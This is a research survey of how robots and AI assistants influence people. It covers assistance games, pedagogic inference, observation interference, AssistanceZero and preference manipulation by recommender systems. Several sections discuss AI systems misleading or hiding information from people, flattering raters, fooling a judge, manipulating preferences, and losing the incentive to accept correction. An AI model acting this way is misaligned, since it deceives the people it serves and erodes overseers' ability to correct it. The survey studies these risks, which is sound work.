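The most important bad case for a robot that influences people is a person who doesn't react to it at all. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) plan a robot's actions around people who either haven't noticed it or leave it to the robot to avoid a collision. In their model, people want to reach their destination without too much effort and without getting close to the robot, except that unconcerned people don't care how close they get.

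The robot infers whether a person is concerned or unconcerned by watching how they walk. The model assumes that people choose at random among 25 possible velocities half of the time, so the velocity the model rates best for a person has a probability of 52% and each of the others 2%. If the robot initially considers both kinds of person equally likely and then sees a step that is best only for an unconcerned person, it becomes 96% sure that the person is unconcerned. A subsequent step that is best only for a concerned person brings it back to 50%. If the same step is best for both kinds, the robot learns nothing, which is likely while it and the person are still far apart.

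The robot then looks for the best path that keeps the calculated chance of a collision below 5% at each step it looks ahead. The total chance over several steps could be higher, though the robot also keeps half a metre away from any spot that reaches 5%. The calculation assumes that the person follows one of the two models or moves at random, but a child who ran after the robot would fit neither model well.

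In a test with a small wheeled robot and a real person, the robot recognised both kinds of behaviour and avoided a collision. Its path was 62% worse when the person was unconcerned. This measure adds up the robot's squared distance from its goal at every moment, so both detours and delays increase it. Amiri and Hosseinzadeh report one figure for each kind of behaviour and don't show how much the results vary over repeated trials. The robot moved very slowly and looked only two steps ahead. They describe the amount of computation as the main obstacle to wider use.

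### Influence with a way out

A robot that always prepares for a person who doesn't react gives up the benefits of influence. SLIDE, a method from Pandya and colleagues, lets the robot rely on a reaction only in states from which it could still avoid a collision without one.

SLIDE is a reach-avoid game in which the opponent's options depend on the robot's plan. A neural network predicts several ways the person might respond to the plan. The opponent may make any movement within the range covered by the responses whose predicted probability meets a minimum set by the designers. If the robot reaches for a bottle and the network predicts with near certainty that the person will then go for a mug, the opponent can no longer send the person's hand to the bottle. If the network gives both responses a high enough probability, the opponent can choose either, and the robot needs a plan that works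 in both cases. The state of the game also includes the robot's current prediction, so the robot can plan for the information it will soon get. Pandya and colleagues take the idea of limiting the opponent to likely actions from 2023 work by Hu and colleagues.

In the test, two simulated arms, one representing the person, reached for two mugs and two bottles on a table. The simulated person always wanted to reach for a different type of object than the robot did, and switched when the robot seemed to be going for the same type. Each planner was tested in 1,000 trials of up to 15 seconds.

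| Planner | Collided | Reached an object | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safety filter that overrides risky movements | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Worst case over all possible movements | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Worst case over predicted movements, ignoring the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was the fastest, and the differences in collisions among the last three planners are small enough to be due to chance. All 19 of SLIDE's failures were collisions, and it never ran out of time. The worst-case planner collided 14 times and ran out of time in 16 trials. It might still be the better choice in a real workplace, despite being slower, because an arm that hits someone is more dangerous than one that waits too long.

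In theory, the worst-case planner should never collide if it starts from a safe state. But this game has too many dimensions to solve exactly, so Pandya and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the value V, and the guarantee doesn't apply to an approximation. They leave checking the approximation to future work. The safety filter did badly because its designers had tuned it by hand without fully allowing for the limits of the arm's motors, so it sometimes commanded movements that the arm couldn't make.

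Pandya and colleagues also tested SLIDE with simulated people who behaved differently from those in its training data. With a stubborn person who never changed their mind, it collided in 1.8% of trials, about as often as before. In one of these trials, the robot tried to get the person to switch, then gave up after a few moments and took another object. With a person who always went for whichever object the robot seemed to be targeting, the collision rate doubled to 3.8%, because this person often did things the network had ruled out. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching to the worst-case planner when predictions are poor, which would combine SLIDE with the confidence method.

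No real people took part in the test. The simulated person followed a simple rule that the network could learn from unlimited examples, whereas recordings of people reaching around each other are scarce. SLIDE also relies on conditional prediction, so it could inherit the error that Tang and colleagues describe. That is less of a concern in this test because the researchers drew the arms' first goals at random, so the robot's choice of object gave no hint about the person's. If the network were trained on recordings of two people adjusting to each other at a table, it might well make the error and predict that reaching for a mug makes the other person leave it alone.

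### Moving to public roads

A robot car that allowed for everything other drivers are physically able to do could hardly drive at all. The strongest sideways acceleration in the German motorway recordings was 1.63 metres per second squared. A car in the next lane that swerved this hard would cross a gap of 1.5 metres in about 1.4 seconds. Drivers pass each other at this distance all the time because they assume that nobody will swerve like that. A robot car has to make a similar assumption, so its safety guarantee holds only if other drivers behave as assumed.

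A company that wants its cars to drive more assertively also has to decide how wrong the cars' predictions of other drivers may be. Siebinga and colleagues say this limit depends on the planner. A car can cope with a driver model that is often wrong if it backs out of a merge in time, but not if it commits early. They propose finding out how large an error a given planner can tolerate and comparing this with the driver model's errors on natural traffic. The company would have to repeat the comparison after making its cars more assertive, since drivers may respond differently to the new behaviour and will keep adapting.

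A company with a large fleet could also test whether its cars cause other drivers to give way. When two moments for starting a merge are equally safe, the car could choose between them at random, and the company could compare how other drivers respond. The choice would not depend on what those drivers were already doing, so the difference in their responses would show the effect of merging earlier. Recordings of human drivers can't show this, however many years of driving they contain. The other drivers would not know they were part of an experiment.

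## Influence when the robot is meant to serve the person

As Dragan points out, a self-driving car has the same objective as its passenger, while other drivers have their own destinations and sometimes get in the car's way. Most of the planners described so far deal with those other drivers, and their designers set the robot's reward function in advance. A robot that works for someone should instead aim for what that person wants, which it doesn't know at first.

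The robot could learn what the person wants by watching them and using inverse reinforcement learning, the method that gave the Berkeley planner its model of drivers. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, see two problems with this. The first is that the robot could adopt the person's goals as its own. If it learns that someone wants coffee in the morning, it should aim to get the person coffee, rather than get coffee for itself. This problem is easy to fix. The harder problem is that the method assumes people act efficiently, as if nobody were learning from them. Someone who wants a robot to make the coffee would do better to explain the steps and show it where the spare supplies are, even though this is a slow way to make one cup.

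### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore describe the situation as a game, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and which later papers usually call an **assistance game**. A person and a robot both act, and both receive the same reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot has only a belief about it, which starts from probabilities that both sides know. Each side sees what the other does, and both try to maximise the same expected total.

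The planning formula for the merging car was R_R(s, a_R, g(s, a_R)), with a reward function that belonged to the robot. For a single exchange in an assistance game, the robot would instead maximise

Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a_R, g(s, a_R, θ); θ)

where b(θ) is the probability that the robot assigns to each possible θ. The robot still predicts how the person will react, and may still choose an action for the reaction it causes. But it scores the result by its best estimate of what the person wants.

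The person also influences the robot, since each of their actions is evidence about θ and changes what the robot does later. The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, because a robot that knows more about θ earns more reward for both of them. Neither behavior has to be programmed in.

Games in which both sides have private information are extremely hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can convert the game into a POMDP. They prove that the robot can play optimally by remembering only its current belief about θ. However, the solution is the best pair of strategies for a person and a robot who could agree on them in advance. Real people make no such agreement with their robots, and the paper leaves this problem to future work.

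### Two staples or one of each

The paper's main example is a game about making paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then works alone and makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Fifty paperclips and 50 staples are together worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 staples are worth 90(1 − θ) and 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. So the robot should make 90 staples if its average estimate of θ is below 4/9, 90 paperclips if it is above 5/9, and 50 of each if it is in between.

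A person who ignored the robot would make two of whichever item they valued more, and one of each only if they valued both exactly equally. A robot that expects this will take two staples to mean that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5. Its average estimate is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If θ is actually 0.49, the possible outcomes are:

| Person makes | Worth | Robot then makes | Worth | Total |
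|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

Making two staples scores the most points on the person's own turn. Making one of each scores 0.02 points less on that turn but leads the robot to do work worth 4.10 points more.

The same reasoning shows when teaching is worthwhile. Making two staples leads to a total of 92(1 − θ), and making one of each leads to 51. These totals are equal when θ is 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the person should switch to two paperclips when θ is above 51/92, or about 0.554. Between those values, about 11% of the possible range, the person should make one of each. A robot that knows this will take one of each to mean that θ lies in that range instead of being exactly 0.5, but it makes 50 of each either way, so in this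 game the person can teach a robot that doesn't know it is being taught.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulated navigation task. The robot watched a demonstration on a grid where some areas were worth more than others, then navigated the grid itself from a random starting point. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. A demonstrator who was teaching also visited the other good areas. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations than after the efficient ones.

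The robot learned most when it assumed the demonstrator was fairly efficient but not perfect. It learned nothing if it assumed random behaviour, and if it assumed perfection, too many reward functions fitted the same path. The demonstrator in these tests was a program that used knowledge of how the robot learned, which few human teachers would have.

### Robots that expect to be taught

If people choose their actions partly to teach, a robot can learn more from them by taking this into account. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) designed a robot that does this. They compare it to a listener who works out what a speaker means by considering why the speaker chose those words.

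The difficulty is that the reasoning is circular. What the person should do depends on how the robot will interpret it, and how the robot should interpret it depends on what the person would do. Fisac and colleagues look for a pair of strategies that fit each other. They model a person who usually, but not always, chooses the best action:

P(a_H) is proportional to exp(β × Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

Here Q is the total reward that the two can expect if the person takes action a_H while the robot's belief is b, and β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. An action that corrects the robot's mistake has a higher Q, so the person is more likely to take it. The robot uses the same formula in reverse to work out θ from what the person did. The Berkeley driver model has a similar formula, but its driver's reward doesn't depend on what the robot car believes.

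In one of their examples, a cook wants to make soup, but the robot thinks the cook is probably making a salad. Only the salad contains spinach, and at one point the cook waits instead of adding it. Suppose the robot was 80% sure of salad beforehand. If it assumes that the cook acts as though the robot already knew the recipe, waiting may be equally likely for both dishes, and its belief stays at 80%. If it assumes that the cook is trying to keep it informed, a cook who wanted salad would probably have reached for the spinach. With a 10% chance that a cook making salad would wait and a 90% chance that one making soup would, the robot's belief in salad falls to 31%.

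With four possible recipes and a fairly reliable cook (β = 5), the cook and robot made the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% under standard inverse reinforcement learning. With a very erratic cook (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%. The cooks were simulated and behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted. In the standard inverse reinforcement learning runs, the cook also ignored the robot's beliefs, so the gain comes from the cook teaching better as well as the robot interpreting better.

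Several pairs of strategies for the person and the robot may fit each other equally well. Suppose a person can press a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. If both expect the blue button to mean the red object, neither gains by changing strategy alone, even though the arrangement is odd. People tend to settle on the obvious convention, and Fisac and colleagues say that robots will need a way to do the same. Their method also remains too slow for large problems.

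### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

A robot that expects to be taught will draw the wrong conclusions from someone who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that watches someone cross a park to find out whether it may walk on the grass. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, someone just crossing the park takes each route half the time, while someone teaching the robot always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

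Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed, and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes that the person is just crossing, the probability falls to a third. If it assumes that the person is teaching, the probability falls to zero, which is right if the person really is teaching. But a person who is just crossing will take the pavement half the time even when the grass is allowed, and a robot that assumes teaching will then be wrongly certain that the grass is forbidden. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, and assumes that a person who is teaching is just crossing, is only less certain than it could be.

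Milli and Dragan prove that the same imbalance holds in every game with a shared reward. Call a person who isn't teaching H₀ and the robot that expects such a person R₀. A person who teaches R₀ is H₁, and the robot that expects to be taught is R₁. If U is the reward that a pair achieves, then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first step is true because R₁ is by definition the best robot for H₁. The second is true because the teacher does at least as well with R₀ as someone who isn't teaching, and the third because R₀ is the best robot for H₀. So a robot that wrongly expects teaching never does better than one that wrongly expects none. The proof allows ties, as in the paperclip game, where R₀ and R₁ make exactly the same things.

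Milli and Dragan then checked this against data from an earlier experiment, in which 60 people moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points. They crossed tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that another person would see their route and learn from it, and that they would also earn that learner's points. Both kinds of robot guessed from the routes which colours were dangerous.

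As the proof predicts, robots did significantly worse when they expected teaching from people who weren't teaching than when they didn't expect it from people who were. Even when people were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, though this difference was not statistically significant. It did better with simulated teachers, so the problem was how real teachers differ from the model.

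Part of the explanation is that the teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were told to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90%, while the other robot's hardly changed. At 90%, it would still have been the more accurate robot, so real people must also differ from the model in ways that nobody has identified. The participants were teaching another person, and might have taught a robot differently.

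When Milli and Dragan gave the robot a more accurate model of people, it predicted the routes much better but did not get better at guessing what people wanted. They prove that a model can be better at predicting what people do and still be worse for working out what they want. Their proof uses an example in which the robot assumes that two goals are equally common, although one occurs twice as often in the data. A less accurate model of people's actions happens to cancel out this error, but a model with the right probabilities does not.

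Milli and Dragan conclude that robots that are easy to teach may be safer to build than robots that infer a lot from what people do.

### Does a shared reward remove the motive to manipulate?

In the plate-carrying example from Losey and Sadigh, the robot brought one plate instead of two to make the person think carrying was hard for it. If the robot's reward had been the person's score, it would have carried both plates, because the honest plan would have scored 4 and the misleading one 2. Likewise, the nudging car would stay in its lane if its reward were the driver's and annoying the driver lowered that reward.

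*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument for AI assistants in general. An assistant trained on people's ratings can score higher by fooling the raters. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on what the person actually wants, and fooling the person doesn't change that.

The robot's uncertainty should also make it easier to correct. Dragan reports that a robot provably has an incentive to accept human oversight if it treats orders as evidence about what the person wants. If someone tells the office robot to stop as it starts on its 90 staples, the order is evidence that staples are worth less than it thought, so stopping is probably the better plan by its own reward function. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* builds on this idea to propose, as his 2019 book *Human Compatible* did, that machines should pursue people's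 objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he expects such machines to be more controllable and deferential. But the incentive to defer lasts only as long as the uncertainty, so a robot that became certain of a wrong θ would have no reason to stop when told to.

This is a good argument against manipulation in which the robot gains at the person's expense. It doesn't show that the robot will never mislead the person, because misleading people sometimes gets them more of what they want. In another of Losey and Sadigh's simulations, a robot pulled a table the wrong way, and both sides did better as a result. A robot in an assistance game would do the same if it calculated that the person would benefit.

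That calculation also depends on the robot's model of the person. The robot in the park could become certain that grass is forbidden and steer the person away from it. Its reward function would be right, but its estimate of θ would be wrong, and a person who tried to correct it by walking on the pavement less often might take some time to find out what had gone wrong.

The shared reward can also leave people out. A car that shares its passenger's reward can still cut off other drivers, since their losses don't count. Including them creates a different problem, which *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies. If a robot maximises the total reward of several people who want different things, each of them has a reason to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers one outcome may act as if no other outcome were acceptable. In the version the paper analyses,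 people show their preferences by making real choices before the robot acts, so misleading the robot means choosing something they like less. This reduces the incentive to mislead, and the paper explores by how much.

Finally, the definition treats θ as fixed. An assistance game of this kind therefore can't represent a robot that changes what the person wants.

### What an optimal assistant may hide

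In the original assistance game, both sides see everything except θ. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) let the person and the assistant each see things the other doesn't. They ask whether an assistant with exactly the person's reward function would ever reduce what the person can see. They call an action **observation-interfering** if another action would have had the same effects and immediate reward but given the person more information.

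The best assistant often reveals everything. In one example, an assistant installs software on a remote computer, and the installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the installation worked and −2 if it didn't. Without further information, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the person shouldn't run it. If the assistant switches on the error log first, the person can run the experiment only when the software works, which is worth 0.5 on average. The best strategy is therefore to switch on the log, even though it may show that the assistant's installation failed. Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere with what the person observes.

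An assistant that has private information may need to hide something from the person to serve them best. Suppose a person has to install CUDA, a software package, and asks the assistant for a list of the available versions. There are six, but only two work with the other software on the computer. The assistant knows which two, but can only remove items from the list. With the full list, the person guesses right a third of the time. If the assistant removes the four incompatible versions, the person always succeeds. In this example, every optimal pair of strategies for the person and the assistant involves the assistant hiding something.

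This seems to contradict a standard result of decision theory, that extra information can't make a rational person worse off. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by considering the assistant's whole policy. A person who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. They prove that an optimal pair of strategies always exists in which the assistant withholds nothing in this wider sense. The assistant also doesn't need to edit the list if it can tell the person which versions work. But messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them, so Emmons and colleagues expect the problem to matter even for assistants that can talk.

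An assistant may also interfere to learn what a person prefers. In another example, a person regularly chooses between two computers for a job. They care a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the brand of processor. If both computers have ordinary processors, the assistant learns only which brand the person prefers. It can instead make one look like a graphics machine, see which the person picks, and use the answer in later decisions. This is a probe like those of the robot cars described earlier, except that the assistant gives the person false information. The assistant has no reason to do this if the person can tell it what they prefer, although constant questions would also be a burden when there are many decisions to make.

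The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose someone has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0 and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary says only which setting is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value, using the same kind of formula as Fisac and colleagues. With β = 1, a person who has read the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 on average, picks it 98% of the time and scores 3.93 on average. A person who has read the manual picks the better setting 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1, and scores 3.86 on average, so the assistant should show the summary. The advantage is small and depends on the assumed pattern of mistakes, but giving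 people less information can improve their choices in this way for any β above zero.

In a simulated shopping task, Emmons and colleagues found that hiding products let the assistant pass on what it knew about them, but also took away the person's own information about them. The more private information the assistant had, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate, though less certain, beliefs. This reasoning fits the edited list better than the disguised computer. Few people know the policy of the software they use, and someone who took the display at face value would believe something false. With a shared reward, the assistant does this only when it expects the person to benefit. That doesn't settle whether it is acceptable, since the person never agreed to it.

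### Solving assistance games at scale

Until recently, researchers had solved only assistance games with a handful of possible goals, such as which gemstones to collect on a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues built a much larger one in the video game *Minecraft*. A person builds a house out of blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten types of block, which allows more than 10^400 possible goals. Both players earn 1 point for each block correctly placed or removed, and lose 1 for each mistake.

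Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant it trained built known houses easily but was useless when it didn't know the plan. Early in training, the assistant's guesses are mostly wrong, so it learns mainly that placing blocks loses points, and it ends up doing almost nothing. They also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, instead of having it share a reward with the person. This helped slightly, but they warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

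Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from choosing actions. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and pick the most promising.

The method needs a model of the person, so Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people in 18 building sessions. Models that only maximised reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted well but built too slowly, because small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning worked best. It completed 75% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for real people. The table shows how this model performed with different assistants.

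| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the person's next actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The training of the first two assistants imitates the usual early stages of training a language model. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings, because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge by itself.

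Real people then tested the assistants. Each person built the same house once for practice and then four more times in random order: alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05, one-sided). They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When someone removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often removed the other wrong ones.

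This shows that having many possible goals no longer rules out a solution, at least when the goals have a regular structure. The set-up was also favourable in other ways, since people saw the finished house as a transparent outline and so always knew exactly what they wanted. The assistant could see everything except the plan, which left little room for the kind of hiding that Emmons and colleagues describe. The study did not test whether the assistant would mislead anyone.

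AssistanceZero also solves only half of the game, because it finds the best assistant for a fixed model of the person but not how the person should teach that assistant. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) addresses the full game, in which a person and a robot take turns. It points out that the robot's interpretation of an action depends on the person's entire policy. For example, to interpret someone taking the pavement, the robot must know what they would have done if grass had been allowed. So when people change how they teach, the meaning of all their actions changes.

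Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way. The actions would be messages in a conversation, and θ would be replaced by a written task description hidden from the assistant. One language model would play the person, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask about unclear requests and would gain nothing by fooling the simulated person. It could still gain by fooling the judge, whose score would stand in for what the person wants.

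## Systems that change what people want or the feedback they give

In an assistance game, the robot shares the person's fixed reward function. But what real people want changes over time, and a robot that lives with someone may be one of the causes.

Suppose a woman values a quiet evening at 5 points and an evening with a computer game at 2. Her household robot can leave her to a quiet evening, or it can promote the game by talking about it and setting out the controller. If it promotes the game, she plays that same evening, and from the next evening on she values a quiet evening at 3 and the game at 9. The robot should leave her alone according to her initial values (5 against 2), but promote the game according to her later ones (9 against 3). Learning more about her wouldn't resolve this conflict, because the robot in this example already knows both sets of values exactly.

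### When actions can change the reward function

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such cases with a **dynamic-reward Markov decision process**, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process has only one reward function. A DR-MDP has a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each θ the person might have, and its rule for what happens next covers θ as well:

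P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

The robot's action a can change both the physical situation and θ, which represents how the person judges things. If no single policy is best under every θ the person could come to have, the process is "normatively ambiguous". The planner by Tian and colleagues can predict a change in θ, but it doesn't determine which θ should be used to score the result.

Under Carroll and colleagues' definitions, a policy influences a person's reward function if that function develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for that objective has this effect.

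None of this distinguishes good changes from bad ones. Here θ stands for everything that affects how someone judges an outcome, including beliefs and moods. The woman's values might move from 5 and 2 to 3 and 9 because the robot wore her down, or because it told her that her sister plays the game online and misses her company. The states, actions and rewards are the same in both stories. Carroll and colleagues make this point with a system that can turn a user into a conspiracy theorist. They show that the influence can seem desirable when the same numbers are given a different story.

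### Which values should count

An objective for a DR-MDP has to specify whose judgement scores each step: the person as they are at that moment, as they were at the start, or as they will be at the end. Over H steps, the three totals are

real-time: Σ_t R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

initial: Σ_t R_θ0(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

final: Σ_t R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Carroll and colleagues compare these and five other objectives. The table shows all eight applied to the example, assuming the woman's values would have stayed at 5 and 2 without the robot.

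| Objective | What scores each evening | What the robot does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Her values that evening | Campaigns if it plans at least two evenings ahead | Favours making people easier to please |
| Final | Her values at the end | Campaigns, even for one evening | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Initial | Her values at the start | Leaves her alone | Holds her to old values |
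| Natural shifts | The values she would have had without the robot | Leaves her alone | No credit for helping her develop better values |
| Constrained real-time | Her values that evening, which must develop as they would have without the robot | Leaves her alone | May permit almost nothing |
| Myopic | Her values that evening, with no planning ahead | Leaves her alone | Less capable, and can still influence her |
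| Privileged | One set of values chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set of values she could have | Leaves her alone | Often permits only inaction |

Over ten evenings, real-time scoring favors campaigning. Leaving her alone scores 50, while campaigning scores 2 on the first evening and 9 on each of the other nine, for a total of 83. This happens even though real-time scoring seems reasonable, since she is the one who lives through each evening. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with two reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, a planner that looks far enough ahead will cause the change. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning use something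 close to real-time scoring, because each click reflects what the user wants at the time.

The total of 83 also depends on the assumption that a point means the same before and after the campaign. If her later values were 0.6 and 1.8 instead of 3 and 9, she would still prefer the game three to one, but the robot would never campaign. Someone who only watched her choose between the two options could hardly tell these cases apart.

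Final scoring favours influence even more strongly, because it gives her earlier judgement no weight. Carroll and colleagues liken it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots in which people compare finished answers. A chatbot can get better ratings by flattering people or hiding information from them before they judge.

Initial scoring protects her from the campaign, but it also keeps using whatever values she had when the robot learned them. Suppose the robot first met her during a craze for the game, when her values were already 3 and 9. If she later tired of it, the robot would still score the game at 9 and try to get her playing again. Initial scoring can even give a system a reason to change someone. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but living as one would make him hate it. An assistant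 that serves his initial ambition gets him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, however unhappy he is.

Shortening the planning horizon removes some kinds of influence. A planner that looks one evening ahead can't carry out a week-long plan to influence someone. But a planner with a short horizon also ignores delayed harm. Clickbait gets more clicks immediately but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks only one step ahead will use it, while one that looks further ahead may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that this problem was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

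Another response is to limit how much the system may change people. That would make little sense for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, since people use these to change. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that stopping all preference change is undesirable because users often consent to such change. It proposes that systems learn people's **meta-preferences**, their preferences about how their preferences should change. In the example, the robot would ask whether she wants to become someone who likes games. The DR-MDP can't directly represent such a wish, because its reward functions score events, not changes from one reward function to another. Asking also has a limit, since a robot that can change her taste in games might change her meta-preferences too.

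Carroll and colleagues themselves propose unambiguous desirability, which requires a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every θ the person could reach. The campaign fails this test because it is worse than inaction according to her initial values. Repairing a noisy heater would pass if it added a point to both quiet evenings and games. The test avoids the problem of scale because it never adds up points from different reward functions. However, a policy fails if it is worse than inaction according to any reachable θ, including one that only an outrageous campaign could produce, so in many settings only inaction passes.

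The examples are tiny and use invented numbers, so they prove that each objective can fail but not how often it would. They also assume that the designer knows every θ and knows what would have happened without the system. The second assumption is hard to satisfy after a robot has lived with someone for years.

### Recommender systems

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated a recommender whose users gradually come to like what they expect it to offer. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could gain more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. One recommender maximised only the next click, and another used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time.

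A third also used reinforcement learning, but its objective gave equal weight to two further scores for the same items. One was based on the person's initial preferences, and the other on the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that picked items at random, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The table gives average totals for 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
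|---|---|---|---|
| Next click only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with added scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but the choices it led users to make had slightly negative value when measured by their initial preferences. Adding the other scores reduced engagement by about 30% and kept users' preferences much closer to their initial ones.

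Before releasing a recommender, a company would want to know how it will change users' preferences. The researchers trained a neural network on 7,500 recorded sequences of recommendations and choices, and used it to predict how preferences would develop under a new recommender. A recommender trained on these predictions scored 15.52 on the three scores combined, almost as well as one trained on the true simulated users, which scored 16.05. The network overestimated the version without added scores, predicting 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the two kinds of recommender correctly. With real users there would be no true figure to compare against, because nobody can observe preferences directly.

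Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of the social network X to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Users who moved were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. The study found no detectable effect on which party people identified with.

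Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) reports that switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in a study of nearly 5,000 participants. The algorithm had also changed which accounts people followed, and those accounts presumably kept appearing in the chronological feed. This may explain why earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effects. It also shows why inaction is hard to use as a baseline, since stopping a system doesn't return people to where they would have been without it.

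The experiment is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, at least on one platform in one country. But an opinion about an investigation is partly a belief about facts, so it isn't clear how much people's underlying values changed. The experiment also doesn't show that the algorithm favoured these posts because they changed people. The change in opinion could be a side effect of showing users whatever kept them engaged.

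### Have robots changed what people want?

Evidence of this kind is missing for physical robots. *Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (Franklin and Ashton, 2022) argues that robots that adapt to their users will change what those users want, and that the risk is high because a physical robot influences people more than a screen does. It cites experiments in which people followed instructions from a robot more readily than from a tablet, and changed their answers to match those of a group of robots. It adds that people can come to like something because they have started doing it.

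Franklin and Ashton conclude that any change in behaviour caused by a robot leads to new preferences. Each step of their argument is plausible, but the conclusion is much stronger than the robot experiments they cite support, because those experiments measured behaviour. Someone may give the same answer as a group of robots just to avoid standing out, and a driver who brakes for a merging car hasn't necessarily come to prefer braking. Sagheb and colleagues also expect people's long-term preferences to shift as robots become common, but they base this on recommendation algorithms, and their own experiments measured only behaviour.

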